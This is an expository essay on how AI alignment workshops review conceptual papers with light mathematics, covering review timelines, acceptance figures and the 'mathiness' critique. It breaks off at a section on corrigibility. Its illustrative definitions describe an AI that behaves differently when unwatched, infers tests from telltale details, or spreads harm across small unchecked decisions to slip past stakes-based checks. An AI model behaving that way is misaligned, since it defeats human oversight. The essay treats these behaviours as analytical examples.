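# How AI alignment workshops judge conceptual papers that use a little mathematics

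## What workshops are, how they review papers, and how alignment workshops have grown

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers and users intend. Some of it is experimental, where researchers train a model, measure how it behaves and publish the results. Other papers are conceptual and propose a better way to think about a problem that has no name yet, or one the researcher thinks others have described badly. Many of these conceptual papers include a little mathematics, and many first appear at workshops. A workshop is a meeting, often held for one day alongside a large conference, that accepts short or unfinished papers after light review.

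A lightly formalized proposal is a paper whose main contribution is a concept or framework, with some definitions, formulas or a small theorem but no full theory and no experiment. Here is an invented one. A four-page paper introduces the "oversight gap" of an AI assistant. The assistant makes n decisions. Decision i has stakes sᵢ, meaning the harm it would do if it went wrong, and a human checks it with probability vᵢ. The author defines the gap as

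G = s₁(1 − v₁) + s₂(1 − v₂) + … + sₙ(1 − vₙ),

which is the harm riding on decisions that nobody looks at. She then proves that if the human has time for only a fixed number of checks, G is smallest when the checks go to the decisions with the highest stakes. With stakes of 10, 5 and 1 and time for one check, checking the first decision leaves a gap of 6, and checking the last leaves a gap of 15. The proof takes three lines. On the final page she argues that AI companies should report their oversight gap.

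Nothing in this paper is wrong, but a reviewer would have trouble judging it. Auditors already check the largest items first, so "oversight gap" may be a new name for an old idea. The proof also assumes that the human knows the stakes before checking, and in practice finding them out is most of the difficulty. Still, the definition could be useful if somebody worked out how to estimate the stakes, or showed that a system trained to look safe would learn to disguise them. Alignment researchers write many papers like this one, and workshop reviewers are often the first people who have to decide which deserve further work.

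### From call to poster

Workshop organizers first publish a call for papers, which gives the topics, a page limit and a deadline. Authors upload their papers to OpenReview, a website that many machine learning conferences use to handle submissions and reviews. Two or three reviewers read each paper, and the organizers decide which to accept. Authors whose papers are accepted present posters at the workshop, and a few also give talks.

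Workshops review papers quickly. At NeurIPS, which is one of the three big machine learning conferences along with ICML and ICLR, the workshop chairs set the timetable for 2026. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, by Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, suggested 29 August as the deadline for papers and required every decision by 29 September. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, on how neural networks work on the inside, set a deadline of 8 May and a decision date of 12 June, according to *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*. Two workshops in 2022 allowed less time. TSRML, a workshop on trustworthy machine learning at NeurIPS, left 18 days between deadline and decision, and AISafety, held that summer at the IJCAI-ECAI conference in Vienna, left two weeks.

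Finding enough reviewers is hard too. Zamzmi and colleagues ask organizers to recruit enough people that each paper gets three reviews and no reviewer reads more than three papers. A workshop with 140 submissions then needs at least 140 reviewers, and machine-written papers, which began to reach workshops in 2025, add to the load. The chairs also bar organizers, and anyone with a personal tie to them, such as their doctoral students, from submitting to their own workshop. At a minimum, organizers must stay out of decisions on papers from their own institution. These rules are sensible, but in a specialty with few active researchers they can exclude some of the people best placed to judge whether a framework is new.

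Workshops differ on whether reviewers know whose paper they are reading. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop used double-blind review in 2024, so authors and reviewers didn't know each other's names. SafeAI, a long-running series at the AAAI conference, used single-blind review in 2023, so reviewers saw the authors' names. It also gave each session a discussant, which few other workshops do. *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes how the discussant criticized the papers in front of their authors and then joined a debate with the audience. For a conceptual paper, this may well be more useful than a third written review, because the author has to answer on the spot.

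Most workshops are non-archival, meaning their papers do not count as formally published and can be published again elsewhere. Zamzmi and colleagues apply this rule to every NeurIPS workshop and let the organizers decide whether to put accepted papers online. An author therefore risks little by submitting an unfinished idea, since a better version can still go to a conference or journal. However, a paper can be "accepted at a NeurIPS workshop" without appearing in any proceedings where readers could later look it up.

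SafeAI in 2023 and AISafety in 2022, however, published their papers through CEUR-WS, a free online series of workshop proceedings, and the AISafety organizers also planned a special journal issue. Venues also differ on how finished a paper may be. The NeurIPS chairs don't want workshops to include work that has already appeared at a machine learning conference, but the organizers of the 2026 mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML took both unpublished drafts and papers that the main conference had already accepted. A paper "accepted at a workshop" can therefore be a first sketch or one that has already been through full conference review.

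### Two filters

People who want to run a workshop send the conference a proposal, and the conference's workshop chairs choose which proposals to accept. The organizers of each accepted workshop then choose among the papers submitted to it. The two selections use different criteria and differ greatly in strictness.

NeurIPS has become much more selective about workshops. It accepted 63 of 106 proposals in 2022 (Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops*), 58 of 167 in 2023 (Lin, Lourentzou and colleagues, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Workshops*) and 56 of 204 in 2024 (Salim, Han and colleagues, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops*). In 2026 it received 477 proposals, of which 454 were valid, and accepted 102, about 22% of the valid ones (NeurIPS, 2026). It needed three cities to host them, with 48 in Sydney, 28 in Paris and 26 in Atlanta. From 2022 to 2026 the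 number of proposals more than quadrupled, while the number of workshops grew by about 60%.

ICLR's guidance for workshop organizers says that the number of rooms limits how many workshops it can accept, while the number of conference papers has no such natural limit. *Workshops at ICLR 2025* (Sui, Alquier and colleagues) reports that ICLR accepted 40 of 122 proposals, up from 20 of 103 the year before. The number doubled because ICLR held workshops on two days. For the next conference, it received 151 proposals and again accepted 40 (ICLR, 2026). Some of the growth in alignment workshops therefore reflects more available space rather than more interest.

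Zamzmi and colleagues describe a good workshop as one where people discuss work in progress, identify common problems and explicitly compare competing frameworks, which is close to what a conceptual paper needs. But their criteria for selecting workshops mostly concern the importance and freshness of the topic, the speakers, the organizers' experience and diversity, the logistics, time for discussion, and an answer to "Why now?" Reviewers of proposals have to read at most three pages on the workshop and two on its organizers. The chairs then balance research areas, and where several strong proposals overlap they may accept only one or two. Salim and colleagues turned down strong proposals on language models in 2024 for lack of space, and acknowledged that reviews of workshops may be more subjective than reviews of papers.

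Workshops select papers much less strictly than they are themselves selected, judging by the numbers organizers publish. A workshop on evaluating language models lists 188 posters from 244 submissions (77%) on its *Accepted Papers* page, with five of the submissions chosen for talks. For SafeAI 2023, Pedroza and colleagues received 48 submissions and accepted 17 as full papers and 11 as posters (58% in all). Two workshops are a small sample, and neither specializes in conceptual work. If they are typical, the stricter selection is among workshop proposals, months before papers are submitted, and has nothing to do with whether a given paper's framework is sound.

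### Alignment workshops since 2015

Workshops have accepted alignment papers since at least January 2015, when AAAI, a large general AI conference, met in Austin, Texas. The *Reports on the 2015 AAAI Workshop Series* (2015) list 16 workshops, most of them a single day long, including one on AI and ethics. The program in AAAI's *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* has 14 papers, on topics including teaching ethics through science fiction, the future of work, and whether a machine may lie to persuade. Judging by their titles, perhaps five would count as alignment papers today. One is "Corrigibility," from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that did much of the early mathematical work in the field. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) calls a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators see as a corrective intervention, such as shutting it down.

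A second workshop followed in Phoenix on 13 February 2016. Future of Life Institute's *AI, Ethics and Society* (2016) listed "AI as a threat to or saviour for humanity" among the topics, along with moral behavior in machines and safeguards for research. AAAI's *AI, Ethics, and Society* lists 11 papers, with alignment better represented than the year before. They include "Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" and "Quantilizers," by Jessica Taylor of MIRI. "Quantilizers" is a good example of a short paper built around one concept and a little mathematics.

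Taylor starts from the premise, as summarized in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), that an agent built to maximize a score will do damage wherever the score leaves out something people care about. An agent told only to make money on the stock market has no reason to avoid crashing it. A quantilizer takes a base distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by expected score, and picks at random from the top fraction q instead of looking for the single best action. No action can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under ordinary behavior, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times the ordinary expected harm. With q at one tenth, the agent picks from the best tenth of ordinary actions, and its expected harm is at most ten times the ordinary level. The argument takes only a paragraph and puts a limit on expected harm, which the advice "don't optimize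 too hard" does not.

By 2019, AI safety had its own workshops. SafeAI met at AAAI in Honolulu on 27 January that year, with 22 papers. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which helped organize it, wrote in *SafeAI Workshop* (2019) that these regular workshops embed safety in the wider field and give good safety research a place to publish. The best paper award went to an experimental machine learning paper on a method for detecting hidden backdoors in neural networks.

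The Safe ML workshop at ICLR that spring had a similar tilt, although it aimed to bring near-term and long-term researchers together. The organizers' breakdown in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019) counted 35 accepted papers and about 100 attendees. Fourteen papers were on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. Only five concerned long-term safety or the alignment of AI with human values, and most of those were not conceptual in the sense used here. Three reported experiments, including Ryan Carey's, which found that quantilizers avoid gaming their score in simple simulated environments. Vanessa Kosoy presented a learning algorithm with a mathematical guarantee. Only Clark and Hadfield's proposal for private markets in AI regulation was mainly a new framework, with no experiment, and it concerned policy.

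Dan H announced the NeurIPS 2022 ML Safety workshop on the Effective Altruism Forum, describing it as the first at a top machine learning conference, to the organizers' knowledge, to discuss existential risk explicitly. The workshop offered $100,000 in prizes. Half was for the best papers, and half was for authors who explained well how their work bore on existential risk, in explanations that engaged with existing arguments. The second half in effect paid for conceptual writing, though as an addition to a research paper. The workshop took place online on 9 December 2022. The announcement doesn't include the number of submissions.

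After that there are more workshops, but the figures are less complete. In *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2026) noted a growing number of alignment workshops and gave three examples from 2024: representation alignment at ICLR, human feedback at ICML and, at NeurIPS, pluralistic alignment, the idea that AI should serve people whose values differ. Their own ICLR 2025 workshop, on how people and AI systems adapt to each other, drew more than 100 submissions, and they brought the subject to the CHI conference on human-computer interaction in Barcelona in April 2026. They had a reason to stress demand because they were making a case for another workshop, but the three 2024 workshops did take place.

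Interpretability has grown at least as quickly. Organizers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop report more than 140 submissions to the first edition, at ICML 2024. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, put attendance at the NeurIPS 2025 edition above 600. The third edition was set for ICML in Seoul in July 2026.

The organizers in 2015, 2016 and 2019 reported how many papers they accepted, while those in 2024 and 2025 reported how many were submitted, so the 35 acceptances at Safe ML cannot be compared directly with the 140 submissions on interpretability. It still seems safe to say that one alignment-related workshop in 2024 could attract several times as many papers as the whole AAAI program on ethics had held in 2015. None of the organizers counted how much of the increase was conceptual work.

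### How many of the 2026 workshops are about alignment

Counting workshops by title is rough but consistent from year to year. The narrow rule below counts workshops whose titles contain a form of "align" or "safe." The wide rule also counts those with a form of "interpret" or "trustworthy."

| NeurIPS | Source | Proposals | Accepted | Narrow rule | Wide rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Sedghi and colleagues | 106 | 63 | 1 | 4 |
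| 2023 | Lin and colleagues | 167 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | Salim and colleagues | 204 | 56 | 3 | 4 |
| 2026 | NeurIPS | 477 | 102 | 4 | 11 |

The four workshops that count under the narrow rule in 2026 are "Dynamic Alignment in Human-AI Coupled Systems," "PALM: Personalized, aligned, long-term memory for AI systems," the third "Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond" and the "Workshop on Child Safety in AI." Judging by its title, the last is more about protecting children than about the goals of AI systems. The narrow count rose from one to four, but the whole program also grew, and alignment's share in 2026, about 4%, was slightly lower than in 2024. Under the wide rule, the count rose more, from 4 of 56 workshops to 11 of 102. Four of the eleven are about interpretability, and another is about trustworthy quantum machine learning.

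The rule is crude. It matches no workshops in 2023, although that year's program included workshops on AI and moral philosophy, socially responsible language modeling, and security among multiple AI agents. In 2026 it misses "Who Verifies the Agents?", "Foundations of Language Model Security" and "Foundations of Agentic Systems Theory." Judging by its title, the last of these might suit the "oversight gap" paper better than any workshop the rule matches. No title on the 2026 list mentions agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical research on what it is for a system to reason, decide and pursue goals, so an author in that area would have to fit the paper to another workshop's theme. The 2026 workshops open in Sydney on 11 December and in Paris and Atlanta on 12 December.

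### Meetings called workshops that take no papers

The best-known events with "alignment workshop" in their name, FAR.AI's Alignment Workshops, work differently from all of these. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organization, has held them in San Francisco, New Orleans, Vienna, Singapore and London, among other places. The *San Diego Alignment Workshop* took place on 1 and 2 December 2025, just before NeurIPS, and consisted of talks, breakout discussions and one-on-one conversations. The next one listed on FAR.AI's *Events* page was in Seoul on 6 July 2026. People who want to attend or speak fill in a form, and the program description doesn't mention paper submissions.

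Conceptual work does get a hearing there. The San Diego talks included Yoshua Bengio on separating agency from predictive power and Cozmin Ududec on toy models of how the length of tasks AI can handle might scale. Such a meeting may do more than a poster session to decide which ideas senior researchers take up. But nobody submits a manuscript, no reviewer writes an assessment and no paper gets turned down, so the series offers no evidence on how the field filters papers. (ILIAD, a conference on the theory of alignment, has both talks and reviewed proceedings.)

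### Why conceptual papers go to workshops

Main machine learning conferences usually accept a paper for a measured result, such as a method that beats earlier methods on a benchmark, or for a substantial proof. No conference makes this a rule, but it is what reviewers are used to. This puts a lightly formalized proposal at a disadvantage, because it has no numbers for reviewers who expect experiments and too little mathematics for those who expect proofs.

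Workshop organizers often invite kinds of papers that the main track has no slot for. The first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop asked for position pieces, which argue for a view rather than mainly report new results, and suggested "what is a feature?" as a question worth clarifying. In 2025 SafeAI moved to the UAI conference, where its *Call for Papers* allowed two-page abstracts on early work. ICLR's 2026 guidance covered support for a track of "tiny papers." In 2022 the AISafety organizers welcomed papers that the main conference had rejected. Authors could choose to attach the old reviews, so the new reviewers could start from what the first ones had found.

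Outside workshops, much conceptual alignment research appears without formal review on the Alignment Forum, a moderated website. An author can post there the same day and may get sharper comments than a workshop reviewer has time to write. But the forum doesn't offer an acceptance. Outsiders can recognize "accepted at a NeurIPS workshop", which is useful to a student applying to doctoral programs or a researcher who has to account for a grant. Organizers know that workshops confer standing. *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes the first academic workshop on the subject as "a lagging indicator" of the field's growing legitimacy.

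When a conference hosts a workshop, it gives legitimacy to a whole research area, and each paper in the program gains some of that legitimacy. The paper itself gets two or three reviews written within a few weeks, and the workshop may accept well over half of its submissions. An outsider can therefore learn little from an acceptance about whether anyone will build on the paper's idea.

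## When mathematics in a paper decorates and does not argue

A formula can be correct and still add no support to a paper's conclusion. Critics call this "mathiness", meaning mathematics that impresses or obscures when it should clarify or support the claim. The criticism is especially awkward for lightly formalized proposals because they report no experiment, so a reviewer who discounts the formulas may have little left to judge except the wording.

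### Mathiness in economics and machine learning

The word "mathiness" in this sense comes from a quarrel among economists. Paul Romer, in *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015), argued that good theory ties each word to a symbol and each symbol to something people can observe. Robert Solow's 1956 growth model does this with "capital", which is a variable in the equations and also a name for machines, buildings and entries in the national accounts. In a 2010 paper that Romer attacks, Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott add an input to production called "location", which has no unit of measurement and which nobody could observe. They assume that a country's supply of location is proportional to its population. Romer asks whether a 70-year-old retiree then adds as much location as a 5-year-old, and nothing in their equations helps answer him.

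A paper can be guilty of mathiness even when its algebra is correct. Robert Lucas and Benjamin Moll proved that growth in their model settles at a positive rate, given an assumption about knowledge that is hard to justify. They then offered a milder assumption, under which new knowledge arrives extremely rarely, and called the two "observationally equivalent". Romer showed that this depends on the order in which the limits are taken. If time runs to infinity first and the arrival rate then shrinks to zero, growth stays at the positive rate, which supports their claim. If the date is fixed and the arrival rate shrinks to zero, growth goes to zero. Observers live at particular dates, so the two cases would look quite different to them.

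Romer worried more about readers than about any single paper. A few papers full of mathiness do little harm, because readers trust mathematics slightly less but still check it. After wasting enough time on mathiness, though, they stop checking. Careful authors then gain nothing from being careful and stop, until only mathiness is left. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the used-car market, where buyers can't tell good cars from bad.

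Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt brought the complaint about decorative mathematics to machine learning in 2018 with *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*. They wrote it for an ICML workshop and took many of the examples from their own work. Lipton recalls an experienced colleague telling him, early in his doctorate, that a paper needed more equations. The colleague was describing how reviewers behave and didn't approve of it. The belief that equations help a paper get accepted is common enough to have produced a parody, *From Zero to Hero* (2023), about a tool that makes the mathematics in rejected papers more complicated.

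One form of mathiness that Lipton and Steinhardt describe is a theorem that doesn't support a paper's main claim. Their examples include a 2015 paper of Steinhardt's, whose discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains" had little to do with the algorithm it proposed. Another is the paper that introduced Adam, a popular method for training neural networks. It offers a proof that Adam converges on convex problems, which are bowl-shaped and have no false bottoms, but the applications that mattered were not convex. Other researchers later found the proof wrong, and people kept using Adam because it worked, so the theorem can't have added much to the paper's case.

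Other papers make claims that are not clearly formal or informal. Yann Dauphin and colleagues wrote that in high dimensions all local minima of a certain kind of random function "are likely" to be nearly as good as the best one. This sounds like a theorem, but a reader can't tell whether the gap between the local minima and the best one vanishes as the dimension grows or is merely small in typical cases. Authors also cite real theorems that have little bearing on their subject.

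Lipton and Steinhardt list a related fault, the suggestive definition, under misuse of language. An author gives a technical meaning to a word that already has an everyday one, and readers assume the everyday meaning applies even though the paper hasn't argued for it. Fairness researchers did this when they took the term "disparate impact" from law and applied it to a simple equation. The term "oversight gap", from the invented paper in the previous section, has the same problem. It suggests that a gap of zero means adequate oversight, but under the formula the gap is zero whenever a human checks every decision, even if the human notices nothing.

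### A formula that could be any other formula

Suppose a paper proposes that

alignment = capability × oversight,

or A = C × O for short. Its author concludes that a system without oversight isn't aligned, however capable it is, and that better oversight makes a capable system more aligned. Now replace the formula with A = C × O², or with the square root of C × O. Both conclusions still follow. They follow from any formula that gives zero when O is zero and rises with O, and the author believed those two things before writing anything down.

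The choice of formula would matter if she compared systems. If system X has capability 8 and oversight 2, and system Y has capability 3 and oversight 4, the original formula, C × O, ranks X higher, 16 to 12, but C × O² ranks Y higher, 48 to 32. An author who wants to rank systems therefore needs to justify her choice of formula and provide a way of measuring oversight that gives "2" a meaning. If she never ranks anything, she can delete the formula without losing any of her argument.

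Compare a definition of a system that behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching. Write x for the input and a for the action the system takes, and call the system watch-invariant if

P(a | x, watched) = P(a | x, unwatched) for every x and a.

In words, the chance of each action on a given input is the same in both conditions. A system that copies files without permission in 1% of unwatched runs, but never in watched runs on the same inputs, is not watch-invariant. If auditors see a harmful action in 3 of 1,000 watched runs of a watch-invariant system, they can expect it in about 3 of 1,000 unwatched runs on the same inputs. That estimate depends on the equals sign, and it would not follow if the author had written only that behavior should be "consistent".

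A reader can also attack this definition. Suppose that tests always contain some telltale detail, such as invented company names, and that a system misbehaves only when the detail is missing. On any given input it acts the same whether or not anyone is watching, so it counts as watch-invariant, yet it misbehaves only outside tests, where nobody is watching. The author must then repair the definition or admit that it covers only watching that the system can't infer from its input. Nobody could find such a counterexample to A = C × O, because every system is compatible with it.

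*The oversight gap* uses mathematics partly as decoration and partly as argument. Its theorem is that checks should go to the decisions with the highest stakes. This would still hold if the author squared every stake, so the exact formula matters less than it seems to. But the theorem does contradict the view that checks should be spread evenly, and people who hold that view can dispute it.

### Do irrelevant formulas impress readers?

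Kimmo Eriksson, a mathematician who had moved into social science, suspected that his new colleagues were too impressed by mathematics. For *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012), he recruited 200 American adults online who reported having a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research, and paid them 50 cents each. Most had a master's degree and 12% had a PhD. Each read two abstracts from well-cited papers, one on food sharing among foragers in the Torres Strait and one on how a criminal record affects black and white job seekers, and scored the quality of each piece of research from 0 to 100.

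Eriksson added a sentence to the end of one of the two abstracts, chosen at random. The sentence, adapted from a paper on reaction times, introduced a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and gave an equation. Neither original abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything else the symbols could stand for.

On average, the abstract with the equation scored 4.7 points higher. The table below shows Eriksson's breakdown by field. The last column is a rough 95% confidence interval calculated from his reported averages and standard deviations.

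| Field of degree | People | Average advantage of the added equation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

Eriksson assigned the equation at random, so there is good evidence that it caused the overall difference. The evidence that mathematical training explains the differences between fields is weaker. People choose their own degrees, and scientists differ from other graduates in more than mathematical training, as Eriksson acknowledges. The interval for scientists also includes a small positive effect. Experience of reading research didn't seem to help. The equation swayed people who had read over 100 reports at least as much as those who had read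 10 to 100.

The effect is also modest compared with the spread of individual judgments, which had a standard deviation of 21 points. The participants were paid volunteers who read abstracts for about five minutes. There seems to be no direct replication. The closest support is an earlier experiment by Deena Weisberg and colleagues, which Eriksson cites. Non-experts in that experiment found explanations of psychological phenomena more satisfying when they included irrelevant neuroscience, but neuroscientists did not.

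### Equations and citations

A second study from 2012, Fawcett and Higginson's *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, points the other way. They examined all 649 papers that three leading journals in ecology and evolution published in 1998. For each paper, they divided the number of equations set on their own lines by the number of pages, and looked up how often other scientists had cited it by May 2011. Each additional equation per page in the main text was associated with 28% fewer citations.

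The drop in citations came from non-theoretical papers, which cited a paper 35% less for each extra equation per page. Fawcett and Higginson identified these roughly, as papers without a model in the title or abstract. Theoretical papers showed no overall decline, and they cited long, equation-heavy papers more. Equations in an appendix had no effect on citations, and neither did up to half an equation per page in papers under ten pages. A four-page workshop paper with one or two displayed formulas falls in that range, though the result may not carry over from biology.

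The physicists Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas (2015), in *Are physicists afraid of mathematics?*, examined citations to papers in a leading physics journal and argued that the data in both fields were too noisy to show that mathematics reduces citations. Higginson and Fawcett (2016), in *Comment on 'Are physicists afraid of mathematics?'*, replied that the physicists had judged the trend from graphs without a statistical test. When Higginson and Fawcett tested the same data, they found 6% fewer citations for each extra equation per page. Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas (2016) maintained their position in *Reply to comment on 'Are physicists afraid of mathematics?'*.

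Higginson and Fawcett have the stronger statistical argument, since a test can detect a real trend even when the plotted data look like a shapeless cloud. But neither side dealt with the more basic problem that papers with many equations may also differ in other ways. For example, they may be on narrower topics that fewer people would cite anyway. The biology result is a reason to suspect that equations put readers off, but it is far from proof.

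There is similar evidence on whether other people can reproduce a paper's results. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019) found that machine learning papers with fewer equations tended to be easier to reproduce. But a follow-up, *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (2020), found that papers with no equations were hard to reproduce, and that having up to five per page was associated with faster reproduction. Proofs were also associated with faster reproduction, up to about one for every two pages. So some mathematics may help a reader who wants to use the work.

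Eriksson's result and the citation studies can both be right because they measure different things. Eriksson asked people to quickly judge work they would never use, while a citation usually comes from someone who wanted to use the work or at least mention it. A formula could therefore help a paper get past its reviewers but then discourage the experimenters who might have tested its idea. That would be bad for alignment workshops, but nobody has followed the same papers through both stages to see whether it happens.

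### Reviewers in 2026, human and AI

Nobody seems to have published the obvious next experiment, which is to add formulas to a conference paper, or take them out, and see how human or AI reviewers respond. Several studies from 2026 come close.

Many human reviews don't discuss the mathematics in any depth. *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark of AI reviewing, found that 42.7% of human reviews engaged substantively with equations or formal results. The figure was 75.8% for reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5 and 28.6% for those by DeepSeek's model. Some of the reviewed papers presumably had no mathematics worth discussing, so the human figure doesn't prove neglect. Still, there is a fair chance that a reviewer won't comment on a decorative formula.

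Human reviewers may also be getting harder to impress with long words. Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, studied 124,615 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR between 2018 and 2025. At the start of the period, abstracts with more long words from outside the field's technical vocabulary got higher scores. An increase of one standard deviation in such wording went with a score 0.142 standard deviations higher. By the end, the figure was −0.015, or practically nothing. To check whether the papers had changed instead, Zheng compared the human scores with reviews that one family of AI models wrote in early 2025, using the same instructions for papers from every year. In the AI reviews, the figure stayed at about 0.08 throughout.

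Zheng's explanation is that language models made elaborate prose easy to produce, so reviewers stopped taking it as a sign of effort. Zheng measured this effect for vocabulary, but Romer had predicted it for mathematics. Language models have also made formulas easy to produce, and reviewers may have begun to give them less weight. If so, Eriksson's 2012 figure would now be too high. But formulas may have kept their prestige longer, because checking them takes more work than recognizing inflated prose.

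AI reviewers are easier to experiment on than human reviewers, and they respond strongly to presentation. Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, built a system that repeatedly rewrites a paper in response to an AI reviewer's comments. It could change the abstract, the related work, the discussion and the description of the paper's contribution, but not the equations, proofs, experiments or results. Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of 10, and about three quarters of the papers gained at least a point. Repositioning a paper against related work and expanding its discussion helped much more than surface changes such as reformatting tables or adding an algorithm box, which was the closest thing in the experiment to a decorative formula. Redescribing the paper's contribution also helped more than adding the box, so AI reviewers may miss old ideas presented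 under new names.

Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, found weaker evidence of the same pattern in 99,277 journal articles. In many fields, ChatGPT's quality scores were more closely associated with long and complex abstracts than expert scores were. They didn't test whether the complexity caused the higher scores.

AI models can also be too generous when they grade mathematics. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had seven models grade more than 1,300 university-level proofs that human experts had also graded. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. Claude Opus 4.5 inflated scores less, by up to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it sometimes rewarded persuasive writing that lacked sound logic. The proofs were answers to set problems, though, so the result doesn't show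 how an unnecessary formula in a paper would affect an AI reviewer's score.

### The case for formalizing early

Mathematics also has a long record of making vague arguments clear. In 1947 Paul Samuelson defended it against the prose economics of his day. He argued that most of the ideas were already mathematical, so putting them into words took "mental gymnastics of a peculiarly depraved type", a phrase that Bruegel's *Mathiness in economics* quotes. Romer agrees with Samuelson that mathematics is valuable, but objects to people who borrow its authority.

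A rough formalism can help even when it is wrong. The oversight gap formalizes the advice to check the riskiest decisions first, and it treats the stakes of each decision as a fixed number that doesn't depend on what the human decides to check. A reader can see that assumption and object that an AI system that knew that only its largest decisions would be checked could do its damage through many small ones, so the best policy might include some random checks. The objection also applies to the advice in prose, but it is much harder to notice there. The watch-invariant definition failed in a similarly useful way, because the counterexample showed that the author had left out what a system can infer from its input.

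Early attempts to formalize an idea also have to come before good ones. Newton and Leibniz calculated with infinitely small quantities that neither could define properly, and mathematicians did not have a rigorous account of limits until the nineteenth century. A referee who insisted on that account first would have delayed physics for a long time. The comparison is somewhat generous to alignment theory, since astronomers could check the early calculus's answers against the planets, and most definitions in alignment have had no such test.

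Defenders of theory on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, the larger community site associated with it, also argue that researchers need theory to extrapolate. People can learn to make sandwiches without a theory because a bad sandwich does almost no harm. With very capable AI systems, some mistakes may be too harmful to learn from, so researchers have to reason from systems they can test to systems they can't, and they need theory to judge which results carry over. Precise definitions also let strangers build on one another's work without sharing the same intuitions.

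Mathematicians have objected that this makes their subject sound tidier than it is, because research mathematics also depends heavily on intuition and context. The defenders reply that people agree far more easily on whether a proof is valid than on whether an informal argument is, and that computers can check proofs. They are right, but a lightly formalized proposal needs more than a valid proof. A computer could verify that the oversight-gap theorem follows from the definition, but not that the definition describes oversight, which is where most of the doubt lies.

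In 2026 a debate on LessWrong began with an unflattering comparison between agent foundations and continental philosophy, especially that of the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan. Lacan wrote about language and desire in algebra-like symbols and diagrams, which gave readers the pleasure of solving a puzzle but brought them no closer to a testable claim. The charge was that some alignment theory does the same, by building on metaphors and leaving its assumptions unstated.

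One example was Andrew Critch's 2022 series of posts on "boundaries". Critch starts from an intuitive idea, such as an employee keeping work separate from private life, and later defines boundaries with an approximate version of a Markov blanket. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside, so that once you know their state, learning about one side tells you nothing more about the other. The criticism that this makes an approximate idea look more precise than it is seems too harsh. An exact Markov blanket rules out any influence that bypasses the boundary, so it passes the test that A = C × O fails. An approximate one allows some leakage, and how informative it is depends on how tightly it limits that leakage. The harder problem is finding the variables in a real person or AI system.

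Some people replied that the comparison combined two different complaints. Alignment theorists can be too loose, or they can be so absorbed in formalism that they lose touch with reality, and these problems need different remedies. Others listed theorists who define their terms carefully and don't write in metaphors. Someone also argued that nobody can experiment on superintelligence before it exists, so work on today's systems may be rigorous but irrelevant. Supporters of experiments answered that current systems at least give evidence about which kinds of AI people are likely to build. The critic said they weren't arguing against agent foundations as such and mainly wanted explicit assumptions.

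The most damaging reply came from someone who likes the mathematics. Theories of agency are supposed to apply to any agent, and since 2022 there have been AI systems that can at least imitate agents. Researchers could test whether a language model updates its beliefs as one theory describes, or whether its internal workings contain the concepts another predicts. According to this reply, few had tried, and most of those attempts amounted to asking the models questions. Romer's complaint about "location" applies here too. The theorems may be sound, but until someone specifies what the symbols correspond to in a real system, no observation can count for or against the theories. Further work can fix this problem, so it is more a reason to test early formalisms than a reason not to write them.

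### From the experiments to alignment papers

None of the experiments used alignment papers, so it isn't obvious how their results apply to alignment workshops. Most reviewers at machine learning workshops have technical degrees, and people with such degrees showed no sign of being impressed in Eriksson's study. This is mildly reassuring, but his equation was nonsense in its context, and a formula in an alignment paper usually has some connection to the text. A machine learning researcher may also know nothing about the branch of mathematics that an agent foundations paper uses, and would then be closer to Eriksson's sociologists than to his scientists.

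A better experiment wouldn't be very hard to run. With the authors' permission, workshop organizers could prepare a second version of each lightly formalized proposal, with the formulas turned into prose. Each reviewer would score one paper with its formulas and a different paper without them, assigned at random. If the effect and the spread of scores were the same as in Eriksson's study, about 160 reviewers would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A large workshop already needs almost that many. A third version with an irrelevant formula would show whether reviewers notice when the mathematics is irrelevant, though authors might be less willing to allow this.

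Suppose reviewers scored the versions with formulas five points higher. They might have been impressed by decoration, or they might have understood the idea better because the author had stated it precisely. We couldn't tell which from the scores alone. Somebody would have to change the formula in each paper and see whether the conclusion changes with it.

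## "Corrigibility" (2015): a workshop paper that was followed up

In "Corrigibility", the MIRI paper from the 2015 AAAI workshop on AI and ethics, changing the formula changes the conclusion. Researchers have also followed the paper up for more than ten years by testing it, refuting parts of it or building on it.

### The problem and five requirements

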